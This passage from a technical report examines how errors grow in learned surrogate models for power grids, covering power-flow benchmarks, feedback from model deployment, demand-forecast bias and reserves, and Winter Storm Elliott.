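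Some systems damp errors. *Fast Surrogate Modeling of Excitable and Oscillatory FitzHugh-Nagumo Dynamics* (2026) tested a surrogate for equations with one fast and one slow variable. After 50 steps, the two variables' errors were only about 0.5% and 0.7%. The slow variable's error fell during the first few steps, as diffusion smoothed it out. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert and Pister, 2022) found, in experiments on simulated and real-world data, that the system's own dynamics had the strongest influence on the size and shape of prediction error. A forecast horizon that is safe for one system may therefore not be safe for another, even if their models have the same one-step accuracy.

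### One step at a time, or straight to the end

A model can avoid repeated steps by predicting the final state directly. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) describes this as moving the difficulty elsewhere, because a state many steps ahead can be harder to learn to predict than the next one.

Which approach is better depends partly on the measurements. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two mathematically for linear systems. When measurements capture the system's full state, a one-step model run forward makes better use of limited data because it has far fewer parameters to learn. When part of the state is hidden, direct prediction has the lower error once there is plenty of data, because a one-step model that omits a hidden variable repeats a systematic error at every step. In one example,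 disturbances in the true system eventually shrink by 10% per step, but in the fitted one-step model they shrink by only 1%, so it predicts that they will last much longer than they do.

The same weakness can affect control. Somalwar and colleagues simulated a system with hidden variables and found a case where only the controllers based on direct prediction kept it stable. Hidden variables are common in infrastructure; the Bornholm twin, for instance, has no measurements of reactive power. A small test on a nonlinear system gave the same ranking of prediction errors, but the proofs cover only linear systems.

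Training a one-step model on longer forecasts is a compromise between the two approaches. According to *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), this usually slows error growth but loses some one-step accuracy. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, and an accurate model has to reproduce that growth, so the training cannot remove it.

### Predicting where errors will spread

If growth depends on the current state, a twin could try to estimate it before each forecast. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, test this idea on simulated networks of 8 to 64 interacting units. At each step they calculate the model's Jacobian, a table showing how much every part of the next state responds to a small change in every part of the present one. The error then follows

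eₖ = Jₖ·eₖ₋₁ + d,

where Jₖ is the Jacobian at step k and d is the new error. This is the earlier equation with a table of sensitivities in place of the single number a. Multiplying the Jacobians together shows which parts of the network could pass an error on and which would receive it. A monitor combines these results with recent errors and the disagreement between several versions of the twin, and estimates the risk that the forecast error will exceed a set threshold.

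Nguyen and Nguyen scored each monitor from 0 to 1 on how well it caught failures without raising false alarms, and compared theirs with a similar one that lacked the sensitivity information. On oscillator networks larger than those in training, the sensitivity information raised the score by 0.13 when the network layouts were familiar and by 0.09 when they were new. In networks that damp errors, the score fell by 0.004 and 0.017. The method therefore missed the target they had set in advance, a gain of at least 0.02 over the strongest alternative in every setting.

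In a separate experiment, giving the comparison monitor the same sensitivity information reduced the gap from about 0.09 to 0.04, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The information seems useful, but it is unclear whether the rest of the new design adds anything. The size of the amplification also poorly predicted where the method helped. The gain was greatest when the connections between oscillators were moderately strong and disappeared when the oscillators were disconnected.

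The study also shows that the most reliable forecast need not lead to the best decision. The twin was used to choose a change to an oscillator network that would help the oscillators move in step. With a simplified twin, choosing the change with the best predicted result gave a regret of 0.019. Choosing the change whose effects the twin could track most accurately gave 0.173, worse than the 0.090 from choosing at random. All these results come from five or six repeats in simulation. They also test only whether the monitor ranks risky forecasts above safe ones, not whether its stated probabilities are accurate.

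### How fresh measurements limit growth

A new measurement can replace a predicted state before its error has grown far. In the example with a = 1.1 and b = 1%, a perfect measurement every six steps keeps the error below 8%, instead of letting it reach 88% by step 24. Real measurements remove only part of the error. If each one removes 90%, the error just before a measurement settles at about 9%. If each removes half, it climbs slowly towards 68%. If each removes only 40%, the error grows without limit, because the next six steps multiply the remaining 60% by 1.77, which already makes it about 106% of the error before the measurement.

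Measurements can also stop errors from passing between modules. By comparing each module's output with a reading from the real system, an engineer can find a fault before later modules change how it appears. Najafi and Mirzaei use such comparisons to choose repairs. However, a reading helps only with quantities that can be determined from it.

Shorter forecasts leave less time for errors to grow, and model predictive control limits the effect of those errors by replanning after every step. But the forecast has to reach as far ahead as the decision requires. If a power plant takes six hours to start, the operator needs a forecast at least six hours ahead, however unstable the system is.

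### When decisions change the training data

New data can mislead if the model's own predictions helped produce them. In *performative prediction*, using a model changes the data it later receives, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a distribution shift in response to the model's deployment. Ordinary risk is a model's average loss on a fixed data distribution D. Performative risk, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) credits to Perdomo and colleagues, is the average loss on D(θ), the distribution that arises once model θ is in use.

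Disease forecasts are a standard example of predictions that can change their own outcomes, because a warning can prompt measures that slow the disease. The same could happen on a grid. Suppose a line overloads on 20 out of 50 hot evenings when nobody intervenes, so a model trained on those evenings predicts a risk of 40%. The operator can protect the line by shifting generation elsewhere. This costs 1 and an overload costs 10, so the operator does it whenever the predicted risk is above 10%. The operator therefore shifts generation on every hot evening, and the line stops overloading.

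Now suppose engineers keep retraining the model on all hot evenings without recording whether the operator protected the line. Protection prevents the event the model predicts, so after n protected evenings the estimated risk falls from a correct 40% to 20/(50 + n). After 150 such evenings it reaches 10%, and the operator stops protecting the line. The true risk without protection is still 40%, so each unprotected evening has an expected regret of 3.

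The same records can make a false alarm look like a success. The log shows a warning, an action and no overload even if the line would not have overloaded without the action.

Retraining can also reinforce a model's error when the model influences which data are collected. Suppose 10% of power poles are damaged in each of two districts, but a model wrongly rates the first as riskier, so the utility inspects 80 poles there and 20 in the second. On average, inspectors find eight damaged poles in the first district and two in the second. A model retrained on these counts would rate the first district four times as risky. Retraining on the share of inspected poles that are damaged would correct the error.

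*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in a model's training sample behave as it predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. The model then looks accurate on the data its developers can check but fails elsewhere. Outside changes make such effects harder to recognise. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models data that shift both because of the predictions and for unrelated reasons, such as seasons or new policies. If overloads become rarer, the cause could be the operator's actions, a mild summer or new solar panels.

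The first remedy is to record every action alongside its outcome, so that engineers can separate protected evenings from unprotected ones. For the power line, they can also run the reference solver with the original generator settings to estimate what the flow would have been. No such solver exists for drivers who changed their route after a traffic warning, so engineers may have to withhold some low-stakes warnings at random and observe what happens. Withholding warnings reduces protection somewhat but improves the data, which is an example of the tradeoff that Rodemann and colleagues identify between changing the world and learning from it.

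## What happens when a learned power-flow model meets grid conditions it was not trained on?

Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that respect a grid's physical limits. A reference solver can usually find the right answer, so researchers can measure how wrong a learned model is under unfamiliar grid conditions and which limits its settings would violate.

### The problem and the shortcut

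In compact form, the problem is to

minimise Σ (c₂P² + c₁P + c₀), subject to g(P, Q, V, θ) = 0 and h(P, Q, V, θ) ≤ 0.

The sum is the cost of running all the generators. P and Q are their active and reactive power, and V and θ are the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, a connection point such as a substation. The equations g require power to balance at every bus, and the inequalities h keep generators, voltages and lines within their limits. For active power at bus i, where demand is Dᵢ, the balance is

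Pᵢ − Dᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ(Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ).

G and B describe the lines, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in angle between two buses. The products and trigonometric terms make this full version, called the AC problem, hard to solve on large grids. Operators often use a simpler version called the DC problem, which still describes an alternating-current grid. It fixes every voltage at its nominal value, ignores line resistance and assumes small angle differences, which makes the equations linear and easier to solve. However, its solution may break a limit on the real grid.

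Operators want a surrogate because they need to solve the optimal power flow problem so often, for example to screen thousands of possible grid states, study what-if cases and plan in near-real time (*LUMINA*; Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026). In *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a conventional solver took about 14 seconds per case for the AC problem on a 300-bus grid, while a neural network took 18 milliseconds, including a power-flow calculation to complete its answer. At those speeds, 10,000 cases take about 39 hours with the solver and three minutes with the network.

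### From a wrong setting to an overloaded line

Suppose generators at A and B supply a town at C that needs 150 megawatts, and identical lines connect all three points. In the DC approximation, two-thirds of A's output goes straight to the town and one-third goes through B. B's output splits the same way, with one-third going through A. The flow on line A–C is therefore two-thirds of A's output plus one-third of B's.

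Power from A costs 20 per megawatt-hour and power from B costs 40, but line A–C can carry only 80 megawatts. The cheapest feasible plan is 90 megawatts from A and 60 from B, which loads the line to exactly 80 and costs 4,200 an hour.

Suppose a surrogate sets A to 99 megawatts, 10% too high. B has to balance supply and demand, so its output falls to 51 megawatts. The flow on A–C rises to 83 megawatts, almost 4% over the limit, and the cost falls to 4,020. The plan looks cheaper because it exceeds the line's limit. If nobody corrects the plan, the line may overheat, or protective equipment may disconnect it and shift its flow onto the other lines.

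Voltage errors appear only in the AC problem. Suppose the voltage drops by 6 percentage points between a generator and a distant town. If the generator runs at 102% of nominal voltage, the town receives 96%, within a permitted band of 95% to 105%. If a surrogate sets the generator to 100%, the town receives about 94%, which is below the band. A generator also needs enough reactive power to hold its voltage setting. If the plan requires more than the generator can supply, the actual voltage will differ from the planned one even if every active-power setting is right.

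### How ML-OPF-Bench tests surrogates

Liu and colleagues released ML-OPF-Bench in October 2026 to compare methods that earlier studies had tested on different grids with different measures. It uses three standard test grids:

| Buses | Generators | Lines | Locations with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 41 | 21 |
| 118 | 54 | 186 | 99 |
| 300 | 69 | 411 | 191 |

For each grid and each version of the problem, the team varied demand at random, solved the resulting cases and used 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They compared three families of method:

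- Data-driven methods learn only to copy the solver's answers. They include linear regression, a plain neural network and a graph neural network, which passes information between connected buses.
- Physics-informed methods add physical rules to training, for example by penalising broken limits or departures from the mathematical conditions for an optimum. One uses reinforcement learning, with a reward based on cost and violations.
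- Hybrid methods run a further calculation after the prediction, such as moving it to the nearest feasible plan or solving the problem again.

In the AC tests, the models predict the active power of every generator except one, and most also predict the generator voltages. A power-flow calculation then finds the remaining voltages, the line flows and the output of the last generator, which balances the grid. If this calculation succeeds, the resulting state satisfies the physical equations but can still break operating limits.

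The benchmark measures prediction error, limit violations, cost relative to the solver's answer, and computing time. Prediction error is the average error in generator output as a percentage of the average correct output. For each type of violation, the benchmark takes the worst one in each test case and averages these over the cases.

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models under two shifts in grid conditions on the 118-bus grid. The first raises the standard deviation of the random variation in demand from 12% to 25% and keeps the same operating limits. The second represents a heavily loaded, congested grid and changes both the demand and the operating limits.

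### Accurate plans that break limits

Greater variation in demand made results moderately worse. The median method's error, violations and cost gap roughly doubled in the AC problem and tripled in the DC problem. The plain neural network's AC prediction error rose more, from 0.306% to 1.549%.

Heavy, congested load made most of the models useless. These are results for the AC problem on the 118-bus grid, where an overload of 100% means that a line carries twice its limit:

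| Method | Error, ordinary load | Error, heavy load | Worst overload, ordinary load | Worst overload, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.306% | 87.063% | 0.5% | 124% |
| Linear regression | 0.518% | 100.550% | 0.2% | 338% |
| Network trained with fixed penalties | 1.088% | 69.080% | 0.5% | 257% |
| Network trained with adjustable penalties | 1.341% | 77.380% | 1.0% | 168% |
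| Prediction, then full re-solve | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% | 0% |

Under heavy load, the plain network's plans also left the balancing generator outside its limits by about 1,700 megawatts on average, so no operator could carry them out. Yet they appeared to cost 25.5% less than the solver's answer, for the same reason that the overloaded plan in the three-point example looked cheap. An optimiser comparing plans on cost alone would prefer them, which is an extreme case of the optimiser's curse.

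Cost can be a misleading measure of accuracy under ordinary conditions too. On the 300-bus DC problem, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost but broke network limits. If one generator produces 50 megawatts too much and another with similar costs produces 50 too little, the total cost barely changes, but the power flows over different lines.

Linear regression still ranked first among the DC methods. The ranking includes violations as one of four measures, alongside prediction error, cost and speed, so a fast method can rank well even if its plans are infeasible. A control room would have to rule out methods that produce infeasible plans before comparing the rest on cost and speed.

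More training data improved accuracy more than feasibility. Liu and colleagues increased the training set for the 118-bus AC problem from 1,000 to 35,000 cases. The plain network's prediction error fell by 83%, but its violation of reactive-power limits fell by 43%. Larger networks did not reliably help. A network with four layers of 512 units had a higher error than one with four layers of 128, despite using nearly five times as much computation in training. These tests used ordinary demand, so they don't show whether more data would prevent the failure under heavy load.

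### Why penalties failed and corrections worked

A physics penalty changes the network only during training, by penalizing violations of the training scenario's limits at that scenario's demand. The trained network calculates an answer for a new case without checking any limits, so its plans are not guaranteed to be feasible.

The heavy-load test also changed the limits, but most of the models received only demand as input, so they could not account for a change in a generator's maximum output. The rise in error to 87% therefore reflects both unfamiliar demand and missing information, and the benchmark does not separate the two effects. Liu and colleagues also used common settings and did not tune every method exhaustively, so a better-designed model might do better.

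The two corrections that worked both used the new limits directly. For the DC problem, projection finds the feasible plan closest to the prediction:

P* = the feasible P that minimises ½‖P − P̂‖²,

where P̂ is the predicted plan. In the three-point example, projection would move the faulty plan of 99 and 51 megawatts back to 90 and 60. In general, however, the closest feasible plan is not the cheapest one. Under heavy load on the 118-bus grid, projected plans broke no limits but cost 3.8% more than the optimum.

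The method that worked for the AC problem checks the predicted plan and calls a conventional solver if the plan breaks a limit. Every test case triggered the solver, even under ordinary load, so the accuracy in the last row of the table comes mainly from the solver. Another hybrid method corrected only reactive power, and its error under heavy load still reached 78%. An added correction is not enough unless it enforces all the relevant limits.

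### What the correction costs in time

With projection, the total time on the 118-bus DC problem was 4.5 milliseconds under ordinary load and 7.4 under heavy load, compared with 420 for the conventional solver. On the 300-bus grid it was 11 milliseconds, compared with about 3,300. An operator who can accept the DC approximation and a slightly higher cost therefore keeps most of the learned model's speed.

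For the AC problem, re-solving gives up most or all of the speed. These are average times per case under ordinary load, in milliseconds:

| Grid | Conventional solver | Plain neural network | Prediction, then re-solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 67 | 10 | 233 |
| 118 buses | 433 | 11 | 564 |
| 300 buses | 14,093 | 18 | 1,553 |

On the two smaller grids, an operator would have been better off using the conventional solver from the start. Heavy load increased the re-solving time on the 118-bus grid to 600 milliseconds. On the largest grid, re-solving was about nine times as fast as the conventional solver, but it failed to find a solution in 108 of 1,000 test cases and returned the uncorrected plan instead. These times, and the exact ratios between them, would differ with other software or processors.

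Another option is to build the power-flow calculation into the model. Nguyen, Deka and colleagues at MIT and the equipment maker GE Vernova did this for local distribution grids with many solar panels in *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems* (2026). Their neural network proposes settings for the solar equipment, a second step adjusts them to stay within the equipment's limits, and a power-flow calculation finds the resulting voltages. Training passes through all three steps, so the neural network learns from the voltages its settings would produce. It needs no solved examples because it minimises the operating objective directly.

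Over a wide range of conditions on grids with 123, 240 and 906 buses, the average objective was 0.32%, 0.92% and 0.56% worse than a conventional solver's. The objective combines cost, wasted solar power and penalties for breaking limits. A comparison network predicted the whole answer directly, with a penalty for violating the power-flow equations. Its average objective was 300%, 74% and 218% worse than the solver's, even though the team passed its settings through a power-flow calculation before scoring them.

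The design was still vulnerable to unfamiliar inputs. When Nguyen and colleagues changed every demand and every solar limit independently by at least 20%, the average gap rose to 9.5% on the 123-bus grid and 15.8% on the 906-bus grid. The median gaps were only 0.21% and 0.06%, so a minority of bad cases caused most of the increase. Almost all of the increase came from voltage penalties, while the economic cost stayed within about 0.2% of the solver's. An operator who monitored only the median gap or the economic cost would have missed the problem.

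### When a line is lost

A line failure can make a surrogate wrong even when demand is ordinary. Suppose line A–B fails in the three-point example. All of A's output must now travel over A–C, so the best plan changes from 90 and 60 megawatts to 80 and 70. A surrogate trained on the intact grid and given only the demand would still return 90 and 60, overloading A–C by 12.5%.

A line outage causes concept drift because it changes the values of G and B in the power-flow equations, which changes the relation between input and output. Jolotia and Pareek (2026), in *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening*, measured the effect on surrogates that calculate voltages and other unknown quantities from given generator settings. On the 30-bus grid, removing the most heavily loaded line increased one surrogate's average error about a hundredfold, and removing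 the two most heavily loaded lines increased it about 260-fold.

Jolotia and Pareek tested a graph neural network that takes the grid's connections as input but was trained on only one layout. Its voltage error rose more than 200-fold after the double outage, even though it was given the new layout.

Their correction, published in July 2026, adjusts the scale of the trained network's predictions without changing the network itself. Suppose A's output in the three-point example averages 90 megawatts with a standard deviation of 9, and B supplies the rest of the town's 150 megawatts. On the intact grid, the flow on A–C averages 80 megawatts with a standard deviation of 3. After line A–B fails, the flow on A–C averages 90 megawatts with a standard deviation of 9.

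The surrogate learns to predict how many standard deviations the flow is above or below its average. If A produces 99 megawatts, the prediction is +1. With the old average and standard deviation, this converts to a flow of 83 megawatts, which would be wrong after the outage, while with the new ones it converts to the correct flow of 99 megawatts.

The full method, called in-context whitening, does this for all the outputs together and also accounts for how they vary with one another. After an outage, a conventional solver calculates about 400 cases on the new layout. From these the method estimates a new average ȳ and a matrix W, which converts the outputs to uncorrelated values on a common scale. It then converts the network's prediction ẑ back to physical units:

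ŷ = W⁻¹ẑ + ȳ.

This correction reduced the error after the single outage by a factor of 13 on the 30-bus grid, 15 on the 118-bus grid and 6 on the 300-bus grid. Jolotia and Pareek also tested all 166 single-line outages that leave the 118-bus grid connected, and the corrected error stayed close to its level on the intact grid. But on the intact 30-bus grid, the correction made the error about five times as large, probably because 400 cases give only rough estimates of W and ȳ. The original values are therefore the better choice until a line fails.

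With 48 processor cores, adapting to all 166 outages took 24 seconds, compared with 534 seconds for retraining. But the timings imply that one core can solve a single power-flow case in about 17 milliseconds, so solving 400 cases to prepare the surrogate makes sense only if the operator wants to examine many more than 400 on the damaged grid. The method corrects power flow, not optimal power flow, so another calculation has to choose the generator settings.

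### Larger grids and unseen layouts

LUMINA is a project led by Argonne National Laboratory in the United States to build surrogates that work on many different grids. In a second paper with the same short title, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, measured how violations change with grid size. Their score combines power imbalances and line overloads and adjusts for the number of buses. They trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to copy the solver's answers on each grid and obtained these scores:

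| Buses | Violation score |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 |
| 57 | 0.17 |
| 118 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 15.6 |

In LUMINA, violations rose sharply between the 118-bus and 500-bus grids but hardly at all on larger grids. The size of the jump is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper gives violations of 9.0 for the 118-bus grid and 15.4 for the 500-bus grid. These scores are not comparable with those in ML-OPF-Bench, which uses a power-flow calculation to remove imbalances before scoring. LUMINA's network predicts voltages and generation directly, so supply and demand may not balance.

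Jin and colleagues also tested models on grids that were absent from training. They compared the transformer with a heterogeneous graph transformer (HGT), which treats buses, generators and loads as different types of object. They trained one HGT only to copy the solver and another with penalties that grow for any limit or balance equation the model keeps violating. The figures are violation scores:

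| Training grids | Test grid | Transformer | HGT | HGT with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 5.05 | 2.06 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 118 | 9.12 | 3.77 | 1.26 |
| 57 and 118 | 30 | 4.85 | 2.29 | 0.24 |
| 30 and 118 | 57 | 1.99 | 1.48 | 0.02 |
| 30 and 57 | 118 | 26.30 | 12.26 | 0.91 |

In LUMINA's tests on unseen grids, the penalties cut violations by at least two-thirds every time, but they did not prevent failure in ML-OPF-Bench. One likely reason is that LUMINA's models receive the grid's layout and line limits as inputs, so they can learn how a feasible plan depends on them, while most of the ML-OPF-Bench models received only demand. LUMINA's tests also did not single out heavily loaded, congested conditions.

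Training on more grids did not always help. When Jin and colleagues added the 57-bus grid to the training data, violations on the 118-bus grid roughly tripled for both models without penalties. On the 500-bus grid, starting from a model trained on smaller grids cut the training steps needed to reach the same level of violations by 84%, but it lowered the final violations by only 3%.

Li and colleagues found that errors were larger at high load and at buses with many connections. They recommend using a surrogate for fast screening, checking these cases with a solver, and falling back on the solver when the surrogate's answer is infeasible. They also recommend reporting the worst 5% and 1% of violations, because an average can hide the most important cases. Worst-case verification goes further by trying to bound the largest violation within a defined range of inputs.

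### How far surrogates have reached real grids

All of these results come from simulated benchmarks, and LUMINA's training data are synthetic because data from real grids are scarce.

Governments and grid operators are nevertheless investing in related tools, particularly for connection studies, which examine whether the grid can accept a new power plant or large customer. In Texas, the queue to connect large customers has reached 438 gigawatts, almost 90% of it for data centres, according to Robert Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026). Rod Walton's *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) reported in December that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, is working with MIT on machine learning for planning new connections. Their collaboration on planning does not show that a surrogate controls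 generators.

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools for grid operations, connection studies and real-time support for operators, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). The funding doesn't show how well the tools work or whether control rooms have adopted them.

Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* reports that PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and the utility Duke Energy are successfully using AI to streamline parts of the grid connection process. This is the closest example to live use, but the tools may not include a power-flow surrogate, since AI can also help with applications and documents.

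Surrogates are better suited to connection studies than to live dispatch, because planners have time to check the results. Suppose a study covers 10,000 cases on a 300-bus grid, and 100 of them contain an overload. A surrogate flags 600 cases, including 95 of the 100. At 14 seconds per case, a solver can check the flagged cases in about 2.3 hours, while checking all 10,000 would take about 39 hours. The other five overloads are missed because nobody checks the unflagged cases. The surrogate could miss many more if the study adds large data centres to the grid and the surrogate was trained only on lighter loads.

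## How do errors in demand forecasts reach reserves and power-plant schedules?

Optimal power flow takes demand as given, but a grid operator has to base tomorrow's schedule on a forecast of demand. If the forecast is wrong, the operator can respond only with the plants and purchases still available in the hours left.

### From forecast to schedule

The operator first forecasts demand for each hour of the next day, along with the output of wind and solar farms. Subtracting that output from demand gives the net load, which other power plants have to supply. The operator then decides which plants to start. This step, called unit commitment, has to happen in advance because large plants take hours to warm up and fuel for gas plants has to be arranged. Next, the operator sets the reserve, the capacity held ready in case the forecast is wrong or a plant fails. During the day, the operator adjusts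 the running plants every few minutes and calls on the reserve if necessary.

*Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) reports that California's day-ahead schedules are due by 10 a.m. and that the real-time market corrects them every five minutes. The schedule for 7 p.m. the next day therefore relies on a forecast that is at least 33 hours old by then. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal utility, a longer 10-day forecast influences both day-ahead power purchases and how plants are run (TVA, 2023).

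California has more than 17,000 MW of solar capacity behind customers' meters, including rooftop panels. The grid operator sees the output of this capacity only as lower demand, so an error in forecasting cloud cover becomes an error in forecasting demand.

### Why the two kinds of error have different costs

If the demand forecast is too high, the operator starts plants it does not need and wastes fuel. If it is too low, the operator may have to run expensive fast-starting plants, buy emergency power (often at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour) or cut off customers.

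Suppose each megawatt of missing supply costs C_under and each surplus megawatt costs C_over. The cheapest plan is to have enough supply with probability

q = C_under / (C_under + C_over).

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the operator should plan for enough power to meet demand with 90% probability. For a forecast of 50,000 MW whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, that is about 51,280 MW.

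The costs are hard to measure. Hong and Lee estimated the ratio C_under/C_over from Californian electricity prices in 2025 by comparing how far real-time prices rose above day-ahead prices with how far they fell below them. The ratio was only 0.78, which gives q = 0.44 and a plan slightly below the central forecast. They conclude that market prices do not fully reflect the cost of unreliable supply and recommend that operators add an explicit premium for it.

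### How a biased forecast uses up the reserve

Suppose the operator in this example holds 2,576 MW of reserve. A shortage occurs only if demand exceeds the forecast by more than 2.576 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.5%. By the formula above, this is the cheapest level of reserve if a shortage costs 199 times as much as a surplus.

Suppose a cold spell makes the forecast 2,000 MW too low on average. Only 576 MW of the reserve is left for ordinary errors, and the probability of a shortfall rises to about 28%. The expected shortfall grows even faster, from 1.6 MW to 175 MW. To bring the probability back to 0.5%, the operator would need 4,576 MW of reserve. Doubling the standard deviation without any bias would raise the probability only to about 10%.

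The same reserve also has to cover plant failures:

| Problem | Probability of a shortfall |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1,000 MW of plant fails | 6% |
| Forecast is 2,000 MW too low on average | 28% |
| Both | 66% |

Together, the two problems raise the probability about twice as much as the sum of their separate effects, so after a blackout it can be impossible to say what share of the harm the forecast caused.

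Wind and solar forecasts add their own errors. If these have a standard deviation of 750 MW and are independent of the demand errors, the net-load error has a standard deviation of √(1,000² + 750²), or 1,250 MW, and the 0.5% standard requires 3,220 MW of reserve. A storm that brings both unexpectedly high demand and unexpectedly low wind output would require more reserve.

### Learned forecasts in extreme temperatures

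Hong and Lee of Gramm AI tested several neural networks by replaying past data on Californian electricity demand from November 2023 to November 2025. They trained each model on earlier records, had it forecast the next 48 hours once a day, and refitted it every 90 days.

Demand forecast errors grew by an average of 24 MW for each extra degree Celsius, and very large errors were more common at temperature extremes. But the trend is weak. Ten extra degrees add about 240 MW to the average error on a grid that peaks at about 52,000 MW, and temperature accounts for less than 3% of the variation in error size.

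Adding weather data, such as temperature, humidity and sunshine, improved forecasts 24 hours ahead for all five models that could use it. The figures are average errors as a percentage of demand:

| Model | Without weather | With weather |
|---|---|---|
| PowerMamba | 7.31% | 3.68% |
| iTransformer | 6.85% | 4.15% |
| S-Mamba | 8.03% | 4.47% |
| Mamba-ProbTSF | 7.89% | 4.52% |
| PatchTST | 4.89% | 4.72% |

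PatchTST processes weather and demand largely separately, which may be why it gained least from weather data. The size of the other gains is uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists an error of only 4.29% for Mamba-ProbTSF without weather on the same grid. Hong and Lee also found that the benefit of weather data varied across seven US grid operators.

A demand model in use relies on weather forecasts, which may also come from an AI model. To imitate errors in these forecasts, Hong and Lee added random noise to the temperatures given to PowerMamba. Noise with a standard deviation of 3°C raised PowerMamba's error only from 3.68% to 3.72%. This is a mild test, since a real forecast can be too warm for a whole region and for many hours in a row.

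The paper compares PowerMamba's 3.68% error with the 4.55% error of the California grid operator's own day-ahead forecasts during a heat wave in July 2024. This comparison favours the model because its figure averages 477 daily forecasts in all kinds of weather, while the operator's figure covers a heat wave. The operator's figure comes from Yes Energy, which sells competing forecasts and put its own error at 2.65%. Yes Energy also reported that the operator's forecast of peak demand was wrong by 3,211 MW.

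### A smaller reserve on paper

Hong and Lee also calculated how much reserve each model would require, as a percentage of its forecast, to cover demand 99.5% of the time. A model can lower this percentage just by forecasting too high. If the operator in the worked example raises the forecast from 50,000 to 51,000 MW, the required reserve falls from 2,576 to 1,576 MW, but the forecast and reserve still add up to 52,576 MW. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety".

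They looked for it by retraining the models to predict a range of possible demand, with most of the weight on the extremes. A further version added a penalty for forecasting too high. These are results for 24 hours ahead:

| Model and training | Average error | Required reserve | Average bias | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer, ordinary | 9.34% | 28.70% | +109 MW | 49% |
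| iTransformer, range | 10.08% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW | 79% |
| iTransformer, range and penalty | 5.04% | 15.18% | +456 MW | 62% |
| PowerMamba, ordinary | 3.95% | 12.91% | +371 MW | 62% |
| PowerMamba, range | 4.19% | 13.65% | +480 MW | 65% |
| PowerMamba, range and penalty | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW | 94% |

Range training halved the reserve required with iTransformer's forecasts, although their average error rose. Adding the penalty then removed three-quarters of the upward bias and raised the required reserve only from 13.83% to 15.18%. Most of the reduction in reserve was therefore possible with much less inflated forecasts.

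The penalty had the opposite effect on PowerMamba. Training became unstable, and the resulting model's forecasts were too high 94% of the time. It also had the lowest required reserve of any model in the comparison, so an operator choosing by that measure alone would have picked it.

### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott brought extreme cold to the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022. The main official account is *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability standards.

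Eight grid operators forecast peak demand for 23 and 24 December one to four days ahead, and 56 of their 64 forecasts were too low. The average error was 11.25% for 23 December and 8.51% for 24 December, while many of these operators normally aim for about 3% or less. One operator's forecast for 23 December was 11.6% too low even when made only a day ahead, according to Power Magazine.

At least some of the forecasts came from models fitted to data, though not necessarily neural networks. For its winter planning, TVA used 24 hourly regression models trained on the previous three years. Most of the operators used three years of past demand in their models, and those years included few or no very cold holiday weekends. They expected the Christmas holiday to reduce demand, but the cold kept it high. In extreme cold, homes with heat pumps fall back on electric resistance heating, and their hourly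 demand at −23°C can be four times what it is at 0°C. A model trained on milder winters has little data from which to learn this increase.

Weather forecasts were also wrong, but they account for only part of the error in the demand forecasts. When some operators reran their demand forecasts with corrected temperatures, the results were still wrong. The two utilities with the lowest errors for 24 December, LG&E/KU in Kentucky and Santee Cooper in South Carolina, had added a manual margin to allow for forecast error.

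Power plants were failing at the same time, and at the worst point 90,500 MW of capacity was unexpectedly unavailable. TVA lost nearly 6,000 MW by 8 a.m. on 23 December, equal to almost 20% of its peak load. Utilities in the Southeast cut a total of more than 5,400 MW of demand at various times, the largest deliberate cut recorded on the eastern US grid. Duke Energy's blackouts alone affected about 500,000 customers, according to Maryland Matters' *A year after devastating winter storm, power plant problems ‘still likely’*.

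Plant failures appear to have done more harm than forecast errors. Utility Dive reports that PJM's models underestimated peak demand by about 10%, but its officials believed they had surplus generation. Ten percent of the grid's normal winter peak of about 137,000 MW is roughly 14,000 MW, whereas PJM lost nearly 33,000 MW of generating capacity within 24 hours and still avoided blackouts. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) cited findings that attributed LG&E/KU's blackouts to unavailable plants and lost imports, without listing the forecast as a cause.

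The forecasts may nevertheless have contributed to the plant failures. Many gas plants had not arranged fuel in advance, and by the time operators told them to run, no gas was available. Higher demand forecasts would probably have led operators to commit some of these plants earlier.

Operators also had poor data on how plants would perform in the cold. More than 75% of the generating units that failed because of freezing did so at temperatures above their documented minimum. A digital twin that used those documented limits would have overestimated the available capacity, even with a perfect demand forecast.

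### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

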